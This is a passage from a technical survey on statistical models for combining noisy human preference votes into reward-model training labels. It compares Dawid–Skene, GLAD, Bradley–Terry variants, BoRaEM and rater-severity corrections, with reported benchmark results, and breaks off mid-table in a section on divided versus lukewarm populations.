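The second case breaks the assumption that a rater is equally accurate on every item. Half the raters get 80% of common items right and guess on rare ones. The other half do the reverse. If the common items compare computer code and the rare ones compare medical advice, the model estimates that programmers are accurate and doctors are close to guessing, so the programmers' guesses decide the medical questions. Gao and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 0.3, the model's total error is at least an eighth of the number of rare items, even with many raters. Majority voting does well here because the programmers' guesses tend to cancel out, leaving the doctors' votes to decide the result.

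Preference datasets look more like the second case. They mix code, medicine, poetry and gift advice, and few raters judge all of them well. A developer could fit a separate error table for each kind of prompt, but each table would be estimated from fewer votes.

### A class has no strength

The model cannot represent a mild preference. A probability of 0.80 for A means there is a one-in-five chance that B is the better response, not that 80% of people prefer A or that A is only slightly better. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, and the model estimates that each rater is 70% accurate, the odds for A are about 23 million to 1, even though only 60% of the raters chose it.

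The model also has to treat dissent on close pairs as error. In the Bradley–Terry model, close pairs draw far more dissent than lopsided ones, even if all raters are equally careful. A rater who happens to get many close pairs will therefore disagree with others more often and look less accurate. Joint estimation can reduce this unfairness, because a pair with an uncertain answer counts partly toward both classes. But the model still assumes one error rate for all pairs in a class, as Gao and Zhou point out, so joint estimation cannot prevent the unfairness entirely, contrary to what Huang and colleagues say. GLAD, a related model, adds a difficulty parameter for each item.

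Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, works out what this costs when the hidden quality is continuous. In his setting, AI judges rate responses on a five-point scale, and the Dawid–Skene model has five classes to match. He measures accuracy as the squared correlation between the combined score and the hidden quality. He proves that the Dawid–Skene model's accuracy can stay below the best possible value however many items it sees, and he calculates the shortfall for simulated judges:

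| Number of judges | Equally reliable judges | Unequally reliable judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The shortfall grows as judges are added. This is probably because a small panel leaves each item's probability split between neighboring classes, so the average class still varies smoothly from item to item. A large panel puts nearly all the probability on one class, and then all items in that class receive almost the same score.

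A model with two classes captures preference strength more coarsely than one with five. If reward gaps follow a bell curve centered on zero, even knowing the winner of every pair for certain gives a squared correlation of only 2/π, or about 0.64, with the gap. Panels of three rarely establish the winner with certainty. If their raters are equally accurate, the model's probability depends only on the vote margin and ranks pairs in the same order as the vote share, so a small panel keeps the order of preference strength but loses its scale.

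Ahn also compares the methods when quality does come in separate levels, so that the Dawid–Skene model is correct. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model must estimate 20 probabilities for each judge, while AGORA, Ahn's own method, uses the order of the scale and needs only five parameters. In one worked case, the Dawid–Skene model needs about 12 times as many items to reach the same accuracy. With two categories this disadvantage disappears, because both methods estimate two numbers per judge. The Dawid–Skene model therefore wouldn't need extra items for A-or-B votes, but it would for a six-grade comparison scale like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference.

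He then tested the methods on real ratings from ten language models, using 100 random panels of five. The table gives the average rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings.

| Benchmark | Items | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
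| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than a plain mean on all three benchmarks. With all the items, it did better and came within 0.001 of AGORA on WMT22. So for panels of five, a shortage of data seems to hurt the model more than its lack of a continuous scale. These results come from AI judges giving ratings, and human raters choosing between two responses may behave differently.

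### Estimation with few votes per rater

MultiPref has about 184 votes per rater on average. HelpSteer3-Preference, with 6,400 raters, has roughly 20 if three people judged each pair. Even if the right answers were known, an accuracy of 80% estimated from 20 votes would have a standard error of 9 points. Estimating the full error table splits those votes between two rows, so each row is estimated from fewer votes. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) adds that alternatives to EM that rely on how three raters at a time answer the same items may struggle when annotations are scarce.

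Small samples can also give a rater infinite weight. If a rater has voted on five pairs and matched the current guess each time, the estimated accuracy is 100%, and the odds, which were 9 to 1 in the earlier example, become infinite. The next expectation step then sets all five pairs to this rater's votes, and the maximization step finds 100% accuracy again, so the estimate never changes. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimated accuracy a small distance away from 0 and 1.

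Most software uses a prior on the error tables for the same purpose. Pullin and colleagues' default is equivalent to adding eight imaginary votes for each true class, 60% of them correct. A rater who gets five out of five then has an estimated accuracy of (4.8 + 5)/(8 + 5), or 75%. With two classes, the default in the user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives 91%. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which collects human comparisons of emotional content, uses a prior on rater reliability with a mean of 83% because its votes are sparse. The choice of prior matters a great deal with five votes per rater but hardly at all with 500.

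A hierarchical version of the model estimates the typical error table from all raters and pulls each rater's table toward it, more strongly when that rater has few votes. Pullin and colleagues report that this version generally predicts better than the original model. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018) also cites evidence that versions with priors can outperform maximum likelihood. Developers can instead fit one table for all raters, which is easy to estimate but weights every rater equally.

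Label switching is a different problem, which more data cannot solve. If every "A is better" becomes "B is better" and every accuracy of 80% becomes 20%, the model predicts exactly the same votes. The votes therefore cannot show which version is right, and a reward model trained on the wrong one would learn to prefer worse responses. Gao and Zhou choose the version in which the average accuracy is above one half, which is reasonable for raters who are trying to help.

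The algorithm usually reaches the right solution if it starts from a good point. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) calls majority vote the natural and common starting point. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) instead started from error tables in which nearly every answer was correct, which fit held-out data better than the best of 30 random starts. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes the start from patterns of agreement and proves that a single round of EM then reaches the best possible error rate. Gao and Zhou's starting method uses how often each rater gives each answer, so it fails when the classes are evenly balanced. Randomly ordered comparisons are balanced by design, so the method fails on them because a rater of any accuracy votes for A half the time.

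A bad solution may also explain why the Dawid–Skene model scored at chance level in the tests by Purificato and colleagues. A solution that puts every item in one class would score about 50% on a balanced dataset, whereas switched labels would have produced a score far below 50%.

Known answers make rater accuracy easier to estimate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used a latent-class model to combine labels from two language models, and set the starting values from 400 human labels. Two raters have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to estimate each rater's accuracy separately, so the estimates also had to depend on the human labels and the priors.

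### The model on preference data

Huang and colleagues ran the model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They averaged the correct-answer entries in each rater's table to get a reliability score between 0 and 1. On MultiPref the mean score was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, which the team attributed mainly to raters having cast very few votes rather than to their being bad raters.

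HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team treated each position in the list of votes as one rater. The first vote on every pair went to "rater 0", the second to "rater 1" and so on, regardless of who cast it. The six positions had scores from 0.479 to 0.699, and the team takes the spread as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But the later positions hold only the extra votes on contested samples, so their scores may differ because those samples are harder rather than because the raters differ.

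The model also labeled more pairs as ties than a vote with equal weights did, 29% versus 12% on MultiPref and 32% versus 12% on HelpSteer2. The team drops ties before training, so on MultiPref the model removed about 1,750 more pairs than the vote did. Some of those pairs probably had a mild preference that a reward model could have learned from.

Training on the remaining pairs helped. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with direct preference optimization and measured how often the tuned model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. The full method also gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

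| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with equal weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the least confident samples | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Disagreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The Dawid–Skene labels account for most of the improvement. On Arena-Hard, though, removing the samples on which raters reported low confidence did almost as well, so part of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs rather than from weighing raters correctly. The gains also varied between models. The full method lowered the Arena-Hard score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained the same way, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

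### Are the probabilities right?

A developer who wants soft labels could use the model's probabilities instead of vote shares. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked whether such probabilities are calibrated. They used 39 datasets with human labels and known answers, for tasks such as image labeling and sentiment analysis. For majority voting, they treated the vote share as the probability that the answer is right, so a 4–1 vote counts as 80% confidence. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy.

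| Method | Average calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 12.0 points | 10.6 points |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 points | 5.9 points |
| GLAD | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |
| CrowdFM, a pretrained neural network | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |

The errors are similar in size but go in opposite directions. Vote shares were underconfident, and the other three methods were overconfident.

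Vote shares understate the probability that the majority is right. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time and split 4–1, the dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, and each of the three remaining votes multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are then 64 to 1, so the majority is right with probability 0.985, while the vote share is 0.80. In a very large crowd of such raters, the vote share approaches 0.80 and the majority is almost never wrong. Singer and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, vote shares from a growing crowd become calibrated only if the raters' average accuracy approaches 100%.

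They also prove that the ideal Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold, so the Dawid–Skene model's overconfidence must come from wrong assumptions or badly estimated error tables. Shared mistakes alone can produce a lot of it. In the earlier mix of straightforward and misleading pairs, on which raters average 80% accuracy, the majority in a 4–1 vote is right 84% of the time, but a model that assumes independent raters with 80% accuracy gives that majority a 98.5% chance of being right.

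Temperature scaling raises all the odds to the same power. Singer and colleagues choose that power using items with known answers. The scaling more than halves the error of the Dawid–Skene model but reduces the error of vote shares only a little. One reason is that the same share can reflect different amounts of evidence. If raters are independent and 80% accurate, a 3–2 vote is right 80% of the time and a 6–4 vote 94% of the time, though both have a share of 60%. A unanimous vote also stays at 100% at any temperature. The correction is hard to apply to open-ended comparisons because it needs known answers.

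The finding that majority vote is underconfident is compatible with the earlier result that majority labels inflate preference strength, because the two concern different numbers. Singer and colleagues keep the vote share, so a 4–1 vote enters their calculation as 0.80. A reward model trained on the winner receives a target of 1 for the same pair.

Singer and colleagues ask how often the majority is right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model should learn what share of people prefer each response. If 80% of people prefer A, the correct target is 0.80, and the Dawid–Skene probability of 0.985 is too high even if every rater is careful. A reward model trained on 0.985 as a soft label would learn a reward gap of log 64, or 4.2, when the true gap is log 4, or 1.4.

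## How do item-response models measure preference strength and rater differences?

Item-response models replace the hidden category with a position on a continuous scale, where a short distance represents a mild preference. They come from educational testing. The simplest, the Rasch model, assigns each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets the probability of a correct answer to σ(ability − difficulty). A student with ability 2 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3.

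An examiner can fit this model because the answer key shows which answers were correct. Most open-ended comparisons have no answer key. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) describes how GLAD, a 2009 model, applies the idea to labels whose true values are unknown.

### Ability times ease

GLAD's creators, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, describe it as an unsupervised version of item-response theory. It estimates the true labels, each rater's ability and each item's ease together, using the same kind of EM algorithm as the Dawid–Skene model. The probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

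σ(ability × ease), where ease is always positive.

A rater with ability 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with ease 2, but only 55% of the time on an item with ease 0.2. A rater with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability is usually wrong.

GLAD multiplies its rater and item parameters, whereas the Rasch model subtracts one from the other, because GLAD's raters choose between two options. In the Rasch model, a very hard question pushes the chance of a correct answer toward zero. That makes sense for a student who has to write out a solution, but a rater who sees no difference between two options is still right half the time. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, keep the subtraction and add a guessing parameter that sets a minimum probability of a correct answer. Their general model reduces to the Dawid–Skene model if all items are equally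 difficult and equally informative and nobody guesses.

Whitehill and colleagues tested the value of modeling ease in a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images. All raters were right on the easy half of the images. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority vote mislabeled 11.2% of images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio as 25 good raters to each bad one, but a majority vote would then almost never fail, so the ratio is probably reversed.)

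The Dawid–Skene model does worse because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. Bad raters look 77% accurate overall and good ones 97.5%, so the model gives a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a bad rater's. On the hard images, the good rater's vote should count about 18 times as much.

Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers whether the smiles in 160 real photographs showed genuine enjoyment, and compared the results with labels from two trained experts. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the images, while majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten images.

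### From ease to reward gap

On comparisons, GLAD becomes a version of the Bradley–Terry model if a pair's ease is the size of its reward gap. Suppose A has the higher reward. The rater then votes for A, the correct answer, with probability σ(ability × gap). If B has the higher reward, the rater votes for A only by mistake, with probability 1 − σ(ability × size of gap). The gap r(A) − r(B) is now negative, so this again equals σ(ability × gap). Both cases give

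P(the rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))),

where β is the rater's sensitivity.

At a reward gap of 1, a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. That rate falls to 62% at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 0, and 27% at β = −1. A negative β can describe a rater who misread the instructions or one with different taste.

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) proposed this form as the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model. Papers on reward learning, such as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), call β a rationality parameter, which is a loaded name. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts from a more neutral description, in which a rater compares two utilities after random noise is added to each. Doubling the noise has the same effect on the votes as halving the gap between the utilities,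 so a higher β means less noise in a rater's choices.

GLAD estimates each pair's ease separately, while the reward form derives every gap from the scores of the responses. If response A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A must score 2 above C, so votes on one pair help estimate the gaps in others.

The sensitivity model also measures preference strength. If 60 of 100 raters with sensitivity β = 1 choose A, the best-fitting gap is 0.41, and collecting more votes with the same split doesn't change it. For the same 60–40 split, the Dawid–Skene model gave a probability close to 1 that A was better. If one rater with β = 1 chooses A and two raters with β = 0.4 choose B, a majority vote selects B. The sensitivity model favors A because its side has the greater total sensitivity, 1 to 0.8, but the best-fitting gap is only 0.3. For close pairs, a vote from a rater with β = 0.5 carries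 a quarter as much information as a vote from a rater with β = 1.

### Other ways to describe an unreliable rater

Crowd-BT, an earlier model from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gives each rater a probability η of reporting a preference correctly rather than reversing it. BBQ, from Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assumes that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, replaces the coin flip with a response to irrelevant features such as position on the screen. Writing d for the reward gap r(A) − r(B), the formulas are:

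| Model | Probability that a rater picks A | A rater who guesses | A rater who reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | σ(d) | no setting | no setting |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | σ(βd) | β = 0 | β < 0 |
| Crowd-BT | ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(−d) | η = 0.5 | η < 0.5 |
| BBQ | qσ(d) + (1 − q)/2 | q = 0 | no setting |
| FactorBT | sσ(d) + (1 − s)σ(b·x) | s = 0, b = 0 | no setting |

In FactorBT, s is the probability of an unbiased answer, x lists the irrelevant features, and b is the rater's reaction to each. BBQ is Crowd-BT restricted to raters who do no worse than chance, since setting η = (1 + q)/2 makes the two formulas identical.

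Crowd-BT and the sensitivity model treat strong preferences differently. A rater with η = 0.75 and one with β = 0.5 behave alike at a gap of 1 and then diverge:

| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 75% |

The rater with β = 0.5 misses small differences but notices large ones. The rater with η = 0.75 in effect clicks at random on half of all pairs, however obvious the better response is. A sensitivity parameter therefore suits a rater who has trouble with close pairs, while Crowd-BT and BBQ suit a rater who slips or clicks at random. Real raters presumably do some of both, and in a model with only one of these parameters, that parameter has to account for both kinds of error.

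*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the Crowd-BT formula but gives a reliability weight to each comparison instead of each rater. Because every vote has its own weight, the model can treat any vote it fails to predict as unreliable. The method therefore has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and penalize departures from that assumption. Using one parameter per rater requires a weaker assumption, because each parameter is estimated from many votes.

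Unlike the other models, FactorBT can estimate a rater's habit, such as often picking whatever is on the left, and still use the remaining information in the rater's choices. Crowd-BT would set that rater's η near 0.5 and discard nearly all of those choices. Bugakova and colleagues tested this on comparisons of how hard text passages are to read, adding simulated workers who always chose the first passage. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable as the number of simulated workers rose to match the number of real ones. In another test, on pages of search results, they mixed workers who favored the left side with workers who favored one search engine. Crowd-BT was more stable than FactorBT in that test, and they did not explain why.

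FactorBT works only if the analyst knows which features are irrelevant. Screen position is a safe choice. Length is riskier, even though raters are often accused of rewarding long answers, because it is what MultiPref and HelpSteer2 raters most often genuinely disagree about. Treating it as irrelevant would remove a real preference along with any bias.

### Whose preference sets the scale?

Votes depend only on the rater's sensitivity, β, multiplied by the gap. If the gap is 1 and two raters have sensitivities of 1 and 0.5, the model predicts votes of 73% and 62%. It predicts the same votes if the gap is 2 and the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.25. We can therefore learn from the data that one gap is twice another, or that one rater is twice as sensitive as another, but not the absolute size of any gap or sensitivity.

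*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) fixes the scale by convention. It shifts the rewards so that their average is 0, divides them by their root mean square, and multiplies every sensitivity by that same root mean square. If two responses have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the root mean square is 0.5, so the rewards become 1 and −1, all sensitivities halve, and every predicted vote stays the same. On this scale, β = 1 no longer marks a perfect rater, although the paper describes it that way.

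Reversing the sign of every reward and every sensitivity also leaves the predictions unchanged, which is the same label-switching problem that the Dawid–Skene model has. Shejole and colleagues start every rater at β = 0.8, which steers the algorithm toward the solution in which most raters are helpful. Han and colleagues rule out raters who are worse than chance, which removes the ambiguity but means the model can't detect a rater who reverses the choices.

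Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change how responses are ranked, but it does change the result of RLHF, because the final step of training multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/τ). Suppose the reward gap between A and B is 1 in A's favor, half the raters have β = 1, and the other half vote at random. Then 62% of votes go to A, and a plain Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of 0.47. A sensitivity model that uses the attentive raters as its standard learns a gap of 1. If the other half were careless, 1 is the better estimate. If they read both responses and had no preference, 0.47 is closer to the strength of preference in the population. The votes look the same in both cases, so choosing a scale requires a judgment about what low sensitivity means.

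### The BoRaEM algorithm

Estimating rewards and sensitivities together is harder than fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model. The log-likelihood has a single peak when every β is fixed, but it can have several when rewards and sensitivities are both unknown, because the model multiplies them. Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, uses Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which adds a hidden random variable for each vote. It replaces these variables with their expected values, then uses simple formulas to find the best rewards for given sensitivities and the best sensitivities for given rewards.

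1. Set every reward to 0 and every sensitivity to 0.8.
2. For each vote, compute z, the sensitivity multiplied by the current gap, and then κ = tanh(z/2)/(2z), or 1/4 if z is 0.
3. Keep the sensitivities fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards.
4. Keep the rewards fixed and set each rater's sensitivity to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the sums run over the rater's votes.
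5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4, rescale as described above, and return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

If a rater judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and chooses the higher-scoring response in seven, Σd is 7 − 3 = 4. With β at 0.8, κ is 0.237, so step 4 gives 4/(2 × 2.37), or 0.84. If the rewards stay fixed, further rounds converge to log(7/3), or 0.85, the sensitivity that predicts 70% agreement.

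The algorithm also uses a prior that pulls sensitivities toward 0. With the default setting, this rater's estimate falls from 0.85 to 0.58. After 100 votes with the same 70% agreement, the estimate would be 0.81. The prior prevents extreme estimates, but it gives a rater with few votes a sensitivity close to a guesser's. Pulling new raters toward the average sensitivity, as hierarchical Dawid–Skene models do with error tables, seems a better default when most raters are competent.

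Shejole and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, every local solution of steps 3 and 4 is close to the best one for that round. The theorem assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a rater with β = 1 would never prefer a response with more than 55% probability. It also requires a number of comparisons on the order of the number of raters times the number of items. For the larger of the team's two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons. The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes from its experiments.

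### How well it handles spammers

For the larger dataset, FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two photographed people looked older. The 9,150 photographs showed people whose ages were known. The smaller dataset, Passage, has 11,763 judgments by 624 workers about which of two texts is harder to read. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the estimated scores put in the right order.

| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Running time on FaceAge |
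|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 seconds |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 7 seconds |

BoRaEM and the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model use the same formula and reach nearly the same accuracy, so BoRaEM's main advantage is speed. On FaceAge, modeling raters improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, which left little for the models to correct. On Passage, the gain was between 1.4 and 2 points, and Crowd-BT did best.

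The benefit was larger when the team added simulated spammers to FaceAge, up to 44.4% of all workers. Some spammers chose at random, some always favored one side, and some reversed the correct answer. BoRaEM and the heterogeneous models held up best under every mixture, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy. Raters who reverse the answer do the most damage to pooled votes because their votes cancel correct ones. If 44.4% of equally sensitive raters reverse their choices, the net signal on close pairs falls to a ninth. A model with a sensitivity for each rater can flip those votes and use them.

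The model can tell helpful raters from reversed ones only while helpful raters are in the majority. In their main simulations, Shejole and colleagues spread rater sensitivities evenly between −1 and 1, so helpful and reversed raters were equally common. They report high accuracy in these simulations, but the result is hard to interpret because votes from such a crowd contain no evidence about which half is right.

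When no raters were reversed and votes were scarce, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than the models with rater parameters, which had to estimate too many parameters from too few votes. The smallest test had 2,000 comparisons from 500 simulated raters, or four per rater. HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 20 votes per rater, so scarce votes are a practical concern for AI preference data.

Aczel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used BBQ to rank 28 image-compression systems. They repeatedly resampled the raters and counted how often each method identified the same winner as an official leaderboard. Among unscreened raters, plain Bradley–Terry with a prior did so 24% of the time, Crowd-BT 32% and BBQ 61%. Among raters who had passed simple vision and display checks, the figures were 99%, 97% and nearly 100%. Modeling rater quality helped a great deal with unscreened raters,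 but screening helped more. (The study's funder, Mabyduck, sells rankings and rater evaluation based on such models, and employed two of the three researchers during the work.)

### Why preference data needs a reward network

Each photograph in FaceAge appears in about 55 comparisons, enough to estimate its score directly. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one pair, which a single rater or a small panel judges once. If each response had its own unconstrained score, a 3–0 vote would imply an infinite gap between the two responses' scores. Chen and colleagues handle sparse data by adding an imaginary item that wins and loses once against every real item. This keeps the scores finite, but developers cannot use it to predict how more raters would judge a pair or to score new responses.

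The scores therefore have to come from a network that reads the text, as in an ordinary reward model. To add sensitivities, a developer can keep the network and change the loss for each vote to

−log σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

with one β for each rater. When the gap is near 0, a vote from a rater with β = 0.5 moves the reward half as far as a vote from one with β = 1, and a vote from a rater with β = 0 doesn't move it at all. Two raters who never saw the same pair can now be compared, because the network has learned from similar pairs.

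With this solution, the estimate of a rater's sensitivity depends on the network. Training raises a rater's β when their vote agrees with the network's ranking and lowers it when their vote disagrees. If the network is poor at judging medical answers, a careful, correct doctor will get a low β, and the doctor's votes will then influence the network less. Starting with equal sensitivities and updating them slowly might limit this feedback, but would not remove it.

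*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes low-rank reward modeling, which gives the network several reward outputs and each rater a separate weight on each output. This is exactly the sensitivity model when there is only one output, and additional outputs let it represent raters who care about different qualities. Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM only on items with directly estimated scores, and they leave reward models that read features of the items to future work. Their results with spammers therefore show that the statistical idea works when items recur often, but not yet that it improves a reward model for language.

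### Severity cancels, but other habits remain

Rater models in testing were designed mostly for graders who score one essay at a time, and the main problem there is that some graders are harsher than others. The many-facet Rasch model adds a severity for each rater. It predicts the odds of each score relative to the score just below it:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − strictness of the criterion − severity − threshold for score k.

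If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6, a rater whose severity is higher by 1 gives the 6 only 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores. Each rater can also have separate thresholds, which capture habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison only if the same person judges both responses. A harsh rater subtracts the same amount from each, so (r(A) − severity) − (r(B) − severity) = r(A) − r(B). This is one good reason to collect comparisons. If one rater scores A and a harsher one scores B, the difference in severity will look like a preference for A.

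Other habits remain after the subtraction. A rater who uses only the middle of a scale shrinks every difference, so "much better" becomes "slightly better" in a graded comparison. A habit of picking the first response doesn't cancel either, because it depends on position and not on the text. Showing responses in random order keeps the habit from favoring either one, but it still weakens the measured preference. If the habit adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, and the better response is ahead by 1 on the same scale, raters choose the better response 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69% instead of 73%, and in a model without a position term, the drop will appear as low sensitivity or a smaller gap.

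### Correcting severity in OpenAI's ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its early work on learning to summarize. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on a seven-point scale for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers, the opening sentences of the articles, and models trained with and without human feedback. Agreement between raters was low (quadratic-weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50), partly because most scores were near the top of the scale.

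Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. T5, a large model trained on human-written summaries, had the highest raw average among the models, followed by another model trained the same way. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both and of the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the top human-feedback model's raw average was too low because severe raters had scored it.

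This explanation is open to doubt because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. When everyone rates every source, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally and cannot change their order. The team also fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources, because a joint model that included the source could not be estimated. Each fit needs its own convention for zero severity, so differences between the corrected scores may partly reflect those conventions. The team describes the work as a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that the raters differed than that the new ranking is correct.

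### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for rater differences after training a reward model, without changing the model itself. He used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the replies from 0 to 100. He trained one reward model on everyone's preferences and then predicted each person's ratings as

slope × reward + offset.

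The offset measures a person's leniency, and the slope measures how much their ratings change as the reward rises. Few people gave enough ratings for a reliable estimate of either, so PEBS mixes each personal estimate with the population average. The weight on the personal estimate is the true variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's sampling variance. When the two variances are equal, the weight is one half.

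Raj tested the predictions on held-out ratings from 1,394 people. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset, no averaging | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS lowered the error by 8.58% compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Adjusting only the offsets lowered it by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes by 0.74%, so most of the gain came from accounting for differences in leniency. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the population average, and it made predictions worse for 28% of people. Demographic groups were a poor substitute for personal estimates. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

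Raj also proves that PEBS cannot change pairwise accuracy when the slope is positive. If r(A) is greater than r(B), then slope × r(A) + offset is greater than slope × r(B) + offset, so the same response wins. The measured accuracy was 68.34% with and without the method, even though one person's estimated slope was slightly negative. The proof covers rescaling after training. Sensitivities learned during training can change which response wins, because they change how much each vote shapes the reward.

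The loss used to train reward models does depend on the size of the gap, and Raj reports that PEBS improved that loss by 5.7% on held-out pairs. He attributes the improvement mainly to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when one person compares two responses, so in the standard loss the improvement should come from the slopes.

PEBS and the severity study both used ratings of single responses, so they correct for leniency that a comparison would already have removed. Raj ran only one test on preference judgments, using MultiPref. A formula had predicted the gains on rating datasets to within 0.2 points, but for MultiPref it predicted an improvement of 18%, and the actual improvement was 0.47%. He attributes the failure to the coarse preference scale, which violates the formula's assumptions. Another reason may be that comparisons already cancel out rater severity.

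## Can a small panel tell a divided population from a weak preference or a mistake?

Latent-class models treat a dissenting vote as an error, and item-response models usually treat it as a sign of a close comparison or an insensitive rater. Either treatment can be wrong, and one panel's votes on one pair can't show which. Consider three populations comparing responses A and B:

- In a divided population, 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B.
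- In a lukewarm population, everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 70% of the time.
- In an error-prone population, everyone prefers A but votes for B by mistake 30% of the time.

Three people drawn at random from any of these populations vote 3–0 for A with probability 34.3%, 2–1 for A with probability 44.1%, 2–1 for B with probability 18.9%, and 3–0 for B with probability 2.7%. The probabilities are the same for each population because each person drawn has a 70% chance of choosing A, whatever the reason. A bigger panel has the same problem, since if 1,000 people vote once each, A gets about 700 votes in all three cases.

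A developer would still want to treat the three cases differently. In the error-prone population, A is better, and the votes for B should have no influence. In the lukewarm population, either response will do. In the divided population, 30% of people will be unhappy every time the model gives the answer the other 70% like.

### Which extra questions separate them

| Test | Divided | Lukewarm | Error-prone |
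|---|---|---|---|
| Two people judge the same pair | 58% agree | 58% agree | 58% agree |
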